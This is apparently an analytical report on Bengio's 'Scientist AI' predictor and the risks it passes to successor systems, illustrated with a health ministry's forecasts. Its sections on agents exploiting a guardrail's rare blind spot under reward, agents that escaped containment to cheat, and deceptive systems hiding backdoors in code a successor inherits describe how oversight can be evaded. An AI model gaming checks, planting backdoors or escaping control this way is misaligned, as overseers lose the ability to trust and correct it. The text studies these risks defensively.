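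Suppose that moving the nurses therefore seems a tenth less bad to her each year. After five years, she gives it a weight of 0.59 instead of 1, and her threshold has fallen from 0.2 to 0.59 / (0.59 + 4) ≈ 0.13. At a forecast of 0.15, she would once have left the ward closed but will now open it. Her threshold changed because of which questions people asked and which answers she saw every week, even though every forecast may have been accurate and the predictor never favoured the city.

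A ministry's values can also change even if no official's values do. Suppose half of its officials care strongly about village clinics. They often disagree with the plans that score best and grow tired of defending their objections, so 20 percent of them leave each year, compared with 10 percent of the others. If the ministry recruits equal numbers of both kinds, the share who care strongly about village clinics will eventually fall from a half to a third.

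Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent either change, because a forecast can influence people even if nothing selected it to do so. The guardrail might help if the harm event included a shift in the officials' values. But any single forecast would shift those values so little that it would almost certainly pass the guardrail, so the ministry would have to limit the total effect of the forecasts over several years.

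The official could ask the predictor how her priorities will change if she uses it for five years. It might answer that she will probably care less about the villages. From that warning alone, she couldn't tell whether the change would be a mistake. She would probably call it learning if she worried less about moving the nurses because she learned that mobile clinics had successfully replaced them, but she would have reason to resist it if she worried less because nobody sent her figures about the villages. The forecast could help her tell these causes apart, but she would need to ask before her priorities changed, because afterwards she might no longer see anything wrong.

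This argument goes further than the experiments, which measured how accurate people's decisions were rather than what people cared about. Albright's finding comes closest to supporting it, since judges changed their decisions even though the forecasts stayed the same. But that result seems to reflect a change in the consequences judges would face for a mistake, and they may have valued leniency as much as before.

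### How forecasts can improve judgment

The case for relying on forecasts is also strong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with the AI system's help and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Of these physicians, 37 became more accurate and only one became less accurate. People who decide alone make many mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75 percent risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations, releasing people according to an algorithm's forecasts could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

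These gains come from decisions made by a machine or with its help. They don't show that people judge better when they later work alone. To improve their own judgment, people need to find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people with no legal training predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right. Similar experiments without immediate feedback found much lower accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the feedback as a flaw, because real judges don't get it, but the comparison also suggests that feedback improves human predictions.

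*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI collaboration gives people too little opportunity to learn and so to adapt how they work with AI. If so, the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found may have occurred partly because people had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. An official who works with the same predictor for years could learn, for example, that it does well in ordinary winters but badly in the first weeks of a new strain.

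To learn this, she could write down her own forecast before seeing the predictor's, note why they differ, and compare both with what happened. This works well for next week's admissions, but less well for the choice between October and December, because the ministry never sees the result of the date it didn't choose. If she corrects her forecasts for that date against the predictor's, she will learn to agree with the predictor even where it is wrong.

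The ministry can also test whether its officials still catch errors by giving them old ambulance recommendations, some deliberately made wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share they catch from 80 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the ministry would need about 290 wrong recommendations in each of the two years it compares. Because the cases are old, the test would not send any patient's ambulance to the wrong place.

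## What later systems inherit when they are trained on the predictor's outputs

A ministry that runs such tests for a few years will have thousands of ambulance recommendations marked right or wrong. Its developers could use them to train a successor that assigns ambulances by itself, even though the predictor would never build one.

They can do so in five ways. In the table, a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation.

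| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor labels training data | Unlabelled cases | A dataset for training another system | The predictor's uncertainty, and rare cases |
| It scores an agent's actions during training | Actions the agent tries | Rewards | The score's value as a warning |
| Developers turn it into an agent's policy | A goal and a situation | Actions | The separation between forecasting and acting |
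| It advises researchers | Questions about designs and experiments | Forecasts that guide the next design | Possibilities nobody asked about |
| Its next version learns from a world its answers changed | Records of what happened after people heard the forecasts | A new predictor | Evidence about options people stopped choosing |

### Copying the predictor's labels

Suppose the predictor gives each of ten ambulance routes a 30 percent chance of being too slow. If the developers need yes-or-no labels and mark every route below 50 percent as acceptable, all ten pass, although about three are probably too slow. A system that learns from these labels will treat all such routes as acceptable. The developers can avoid this by training the system on the probabilities instead.

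Later systems can mistake the predictor's answers for new evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and hospital data favour it by four to one, so the predictor gives it a probability of 0.8. If the next version counts both the data and this answer as evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to one and the probability rises to 0.94. If the version after that counts both the data and the 0.94, the odds reach 64 to one and the probability 0.985, though nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

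The exact posterior avoids this error. If the data D fully determine an answer A, then

P(*y* | D, A) = P(*y* | D),

so reading the answer changes nothing. But the next version must still have the original data and be able to tell where the answer came from. The Scientist AI format makes this easier, because a record can state that a certain version returned 0.8 on a certain date without stating anything about the claim itself.

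Errors build up across generations of models when the original data are gone. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

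Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose one hospital record in 1,000 mentions an unusual strain of influenza, and a model writes 1,000 new records, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions the strain is 37 percent. If that happens, a successor that learns only from the new records can't recover it.

Later research found that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a series of simple regression models. The tenth model's error is ten times the first one's if each model's output replaces the earlier data, but only about 1.55 times if developers add the output to the earlier data, and in that case the ratio never exceeds 1.64. But in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even 1 percent of synthetic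 data can stop a regression model from improving as its dataset grows.

These results apply only partly to a predictor trained to approximate a posterior. It can pass on probabilities instead of randomly sampled text, so a rare strain won't necessarily disappear by chance. But if the predictor wrongly gives the strain a probability of almost zero, its successor may learn the same mistake from every label that depends on that probability.

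Labels can also transmit traits that nobody can see in them. For their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers from its output, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had learned harmful behaviour. The model trained on these numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of the test questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models in the control groups.

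The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same initial network, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it.

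The proof does not require the teacher to have goals, so a predictor's errors could spread in the same way as a preference for owls. If the ministry's new system starts from the same initial network as the predictor, training it on the predictor's labels about road traffic might also give it the predictor's optimistic bias about hospital transfers. Training that reached the exact posterior would remove this bias, because the posterior determines every answer. Real training stops before that point, so developers have reason to start the new system from a different network.

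The predictor may itself inherit errors from language models before it labels anything. In a podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the host suggested using language models to record who said what and to compile a first set of verified facts. Bengio said this was exactly the plan, and thought that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts would make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are random, but a language model's errors may all be biased in the same direction.

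### When a student outgrows its labels

A successor can also be better than the labels it learns from. In the 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 would get with correct labels. If those scores are 60 and 90 percent, a score of 75 percent closes half the gap. On language tasks, training on the weak labels alone closed about half the gap on average. A method that encouraged GPT-4 to give more weight to its own confident answers brought its performance close to GPT-3.5's. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer.

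Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur explained part of this gain in 2024. For a simplified regression problem in which the student is able to represent the truth, they proved that

student's error ≤ labels' error − disagreement between student and labels,

where all three are average squared differences. If the labels have an error of 0.10 and the trained student still differs from them by 0.04, its own error is at most 0.06. The student improves on the labels only where it fails to reproduce them. If it is flexible enough to copy every mistake, the disagreement is zero and the theorem promises no improvement.

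A more capable successor may therefore correct random slips, which are hard to reproduce, but still copy a consistent mistake. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might find human errors easy to imitate. A successor trained toward a posterior can also avoid copying the mistake if its data record each label as something the earlier predictor returned. Patient complaints, for example, could then lead it to give the earlier labels no weight for a certain kind of transfer. An agent rewarded according to those labels has no incentive to look for such evidence.

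### A labeller with one blind spot

Suppose the predictor labels a million past decisions by hospital schedulers, of which 100,000 were harmful. It misses only 100 of the harmful ones, or 0.1 percent. In all 100, a scheduler moved a patient to another hospital just before the legal waiting limit expired. The move restarted the patient's waiting time on paper, and the patient waited twice as long.

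One team trains a system to imitate the decisions that passed. These consist of 900,000 acceptable decisions and 100 harmful transfers, so the system makes a harmful transfer about once in 9,000 decisions. This is a large improvement on the schedulers, who did some kind of harm in one decision out of ten.

Another team starts with the same imitator and gives it rewards for short official waiting times, as long as the predictor passes its actions. The transfer trick now earns more than honest scheduling. A common training method balances rewards against a penalty for departing from the original behaviour. In its ideal form, this gives

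new odds of the trick = old odds × e^*s*,

where *s* is the trick's extra reward divided by the strength of the penalty.

| Extra reward relative to penalty (*s*) | Share of decisions that use the trick | Share the predictor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | 100% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 100% |

The trick accounts for half of all decisions when *s* reaches ln 9,000, or about 9.1. If the predictor missed a tenth as many of these transfers, that point would rise only to 11.4. The rarity of a blind spot therefore offers little protection against a system that benefits from exploiting it. The last column never changes, so the developers would see a perfect record while almost every decision did harm.

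The danger comes from the other reward. If only passing were rewarded, the trick would earn no more than honest scheduling, and its share would remain at one in 9,000. The danger also depends on how the errors are distributed. If the 100 misses fell at random among all the harmful decisions, any particular trick would get through only once in 1,000 attempts and would rarely be worth trying.

Using the predictor's score as a reward also makes it unreliable as a check on the finished agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent could find a loophole in a guardrail if it learned which of its past actions the guardrail had rejected. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the predictor's assessment with different kinds of controls that are partly independent of it. In the scheduling example, a clerk who called a few patients each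 week to ask how long they had waited would soon discover the trick.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the same interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio gives his fullest account of how an agent could be derived from the predictor. Developers would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal in a given situation. The answers to enough of these questions would amount to a policy.

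A system can turn these answers into actions in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose human schedulers choose a careful plan 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 10 percent of the time. The careful plan succeeds with probability 0.5 and the aggressive one with probability 0.9. A system that always takes the plan most likely to succeed will choose the aggressive one every time. A system could instead choose each plan with the probability that a scheduler used it, given that the scheduler succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the weights are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the careful plan and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the aggressive one, so this system would choose the careful plan about 83 percent of the time.

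The first method selects actions for their predicted consequences. If developers trained the predictor's own network this way, they would introduce the kind of signal that consequence-invariant training excludes. The second method keeps the policy close to a posterior, since "which plan did a successful scheduler use?" is an ordinary question about the world. Bengio's remarks in the interview fit either method, because he said only that the training would be a modified version that provides the same kind of guarantees.

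The second method also has a weakness, because agents can succeed by cheating. Bengio said that the system could learn from the recorded experience of any agent. That would include the AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, which he describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 blog post. A system that relies on what successful agents did will give cheating some weight wherever it worked, unless the safety goal rules it out. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. An agent built from the predictor would therefore inherit knowledge of right and wrong but no commitment to act on it, and people would have to supply the safety goal.

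In the interview, Bengio worried most that a clever policy might find the guardrail's mistakes. He accepted that no guardrail will ever be perfect and proposed two defences. The first is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject actions it can't evaluate reliably. The second is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of questions, and to prevent the policy from optimizing heavily where the guardrail is uncertain.

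Sharing a network removes the contest between the policy and the guardrail, but it also gives them the same false beliefs. Suppose the policy proposes a harmful action once in 100 decisions and the guardrail misses one such action in 100. If their errors are independent, harm gets through once in 10,000 decisions. If one false belief causes both errors, harm can get through once in 100. Uncertainty estimates help only if the network is uncertain about the false belief. The host made a related argument for a separate predictor, saying that even a less intelligent monitor is at least an independent judge of an agent built differently.

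Bengio claimed that both the predictor and the agent have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, which he defined as one that a randomly initialised network could reach only by extraordinary luck. He expects training to push the system away from these goals, because reaching one would require large deviations from the Bayesian predictor, and training penalises such deviations. He added that the guarantee depends on certain features of training, such as injecting noise.

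The argument is harder to make for an agent. Training must push a useful agent toward many things that a random network can't do, such as running an ambulance service. The guarantee therefore requires training to favour the user's goal without also favouring harms that help to reach it. The transfer trick is one of those harms, and it takes so little skill that it may not count as challenging.

The published design also differs from the one in the interview, which would train a policy into the predictor's network and so put goal-directed behaviour back into the weights. The published design keeps any agency in explicit code outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 paper leaves safety cases for agents built on the predictor to future work, so the claim that an agent can share the predictor's guarantees rests on Bengio's description.

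*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a forum post that accompanied the interview, mentions critics who argue that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late because leading AI systems advance so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio partly agreed with both objections, saying that early versions will probably not meet all the conditions of the proofs, and that an agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing systems, which LawZero can't afford.

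His answer is to proceed in stages. A guardrail for other companies' agents would come first, to gain time. LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also continue training large existing models with the new objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. With this method, the existing model's tendencies can carry over, and the developers would have to show by experiment that further training removes them.

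The host also questioned whether this kind of training would produce more capable systems, as Bengio expects, since AI companies would then presumably be investing in it already. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do. Both explanations are possible, and only a working system can show whether the expected gain in ability is real.

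### Advice on the next design

Researchers can also use the predictor as an adviser and design the next system themselves. Bengio considers it especially dangerous to use present AI systems at this stage, because a deceptive system could hide a backdoor in the code it writes, and later versions could use that backdoor to escape human control. In the interview he asked AI companies not to let an untrusted system design its successor.

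Testing may not reveal a backdoor that opens only when the program receives a particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a million random tests would have only about a one in 4,300 chance of finding it. A predictor without goals would have no reason to plant a backdoor, but it could fail to notice one that a person or another AI system had planted. Researchers who trusted its estimate would then build the backdoor into the next system.

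A predictor can also influence a design by suggesting what to test. Bengio explained that a good predictor can estimate an experiment's information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose researchers think two theories of why a system fails are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. For another experiment, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The researchers will naturally run the first experiment, because its information gain is 0.53 bits and the other's is 0.007 bits.

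But this calculation covers only the theories the predictor considers. If the real cause is a third one that neither the researchers nor the Explainer has proposed, an experiment that would expose it may look worthless. Successive designs could then become very good at avoiding known failures while keeping the same unknown flaw. Researchers can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for ideas the predictor rates as unpromising, although these tests will usually seem like a waste of money.

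### Learning from a world that forecasts have changed

A predictor influences the next version even if the developers don't train the new one on the old one's labels. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would currently need retraining or further training to learn from the new observations that its use produces. Those observations include the ministry's hospital records, which partly reflect what officials did after reading the old forecasts.

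Suppose that before the ministry had a predictor, bed shortages followed 60 percent of early influenza waves. The predictor now warns of the danger, the ministry opens reserve wards every time, and shortages follow only 10 percent of early waves. A new version that learned only the recent correlation between early waves and shortages would put the risk at 10 percent, without accounting for the warnings and reserve wards that had lowered it. Officials who relied on that forecast would leave the wards closed, and the risk would return to 60 percent.

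To avoid this mistake, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat a released forecast as an intervention, something that changes the future without being evidence about the past. They suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They also sketch a training objective in which one part fits explanations to past records and the other derives forecasts from those explanations. A block on the learning signal keeps forecast errors from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this is enough to meet their formal requirement.

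Even a perfect causal method needs data on what happens when the wards stay closed. If the ministry opens them after every warning, the successor must rely on records from earlier winters, which become less relevant as hospitals and viruses change. The ministry could choose at random in districts where officials consider the two options about equally good. It could hardly do so where it expects acting on the warning to save lives, so the most important decisions will still have the least evidence.

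Forecasts can also leave misleading records by changing the outcomes they predict. Suppose people take precautions against a shortage only if its published risk is at least 30 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent with precautions and 40 percent without them, no published figure can be accurate. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can then choose a figure that approximately minimises the mismatch between the published and true risk. The best whole-number choice here is 29 percent, which is wrong by 11 points, while 30 percent is wrong by 20.

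The more accurate forecast leaves the public unprepared and quadruples the risk. The scaffold's rules allow both the size of the mismatch and the predicted harm as criteria, so its designers must decide which takes priority. If they put safety first and publish 30 percent every year, shortages will occur in only 10 percent of those winters. Someone who judged the predictor by its track record might then replace it with one that published 29 percent.

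### Choosing which version to keep

Consequence-invariant training rules out keeping whichever version of the predictor proves most accurate in use. As described earlier, a low forecast of a bed shortage may prove accurate by keeping people calm, and a high one by sending worried people to the hospitals. Suppose the low forecast is 10 percent and the high one is 95 percent. The average Brier score of an accurate forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the low forecast and about 0.05 for the high one. Lower scores are better, so developers who chose the version with the smaller measured error would keep the one that sends more people to the hospitals. LawZero compares this kind of steering to a footballer predicting that his own team will lose and then deliberately throwing the game.

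The problem can return because later datasets may record the effects of earlier forecasts. If developers continue to train the version that published the 95 percent forecast and score the result on last winter's records, it may get credit for outcomes that its predecessor's forecast caused. Training each version from scratch gives more protection, though the new version still learns from data that earlier forecasts affected.

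Developers can also select for what officials like without writing a reward into the code. Suppose they train *k* versions, let officials try them all, and keep the one officials like best. The choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information about what officials like, or 3 bits for eight versions. It also multiplies the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by at most *k*, because the chosen version can be dangerous only if at least one of the *k* versions is. If one version in a million is dangerous, the risk when choosing among eight is at most eight in a million.

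Even three bits of selection per round can accumulate. Suppose the eight versions' forecasts of a bed shortage vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the minister always picks the version with the lowest forecast. That version's forecast will be about 2.8 points below the average. If developers start from scratch each year, the bias stays at 2.8 points. If they build each year's eight versions from the one chosen the year before, and the variation stays the same, the bias reaches about 14 points after five years. Ten such rounds would apply up to 30 bits of selection, enough to pick out one possibility in a billion.

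To prevent this, people have to ignore information they would normally consider useful. Developers would choose the measure for comparing versions before anyone used them, compute it from the fixed dataset, and keep the selection team from learning which version officials preferred. Medical researchers similarly hide from doctors which patients received a drug.

Strict adherence would be unreasonable if a version did serious damage, since the developers would have to withdraw it. Withdrawing a version is also selection by consequences, but a much weaker form, since ruling out one of eight versions provides only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19, bits of information. The ministry could permit such withdrawals for reasons it had listed in advance, and keep count of the withdrawals.

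An auditor could check much of this. If developers stored every version and the dataset, she could recompute the measure and confirm that they chose the version with the best result. She could also use the computing centre's records to look for deleted versions. If one training run takes 1,000 chip-days and the centre recorded 8,000, she would expect eight versions and would ask questions if she found only three. She could also check that each training record shows which forecasts officials had seen and what they did next.

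She couldn't check what the developers knew when they chose the measure. A team that had heard officials praise the cheerful version could, in good faith, pick a measure on which that version did well. An outside body could choose the measure instead, but its members would also know from the newspapers which forecasts the public liked.
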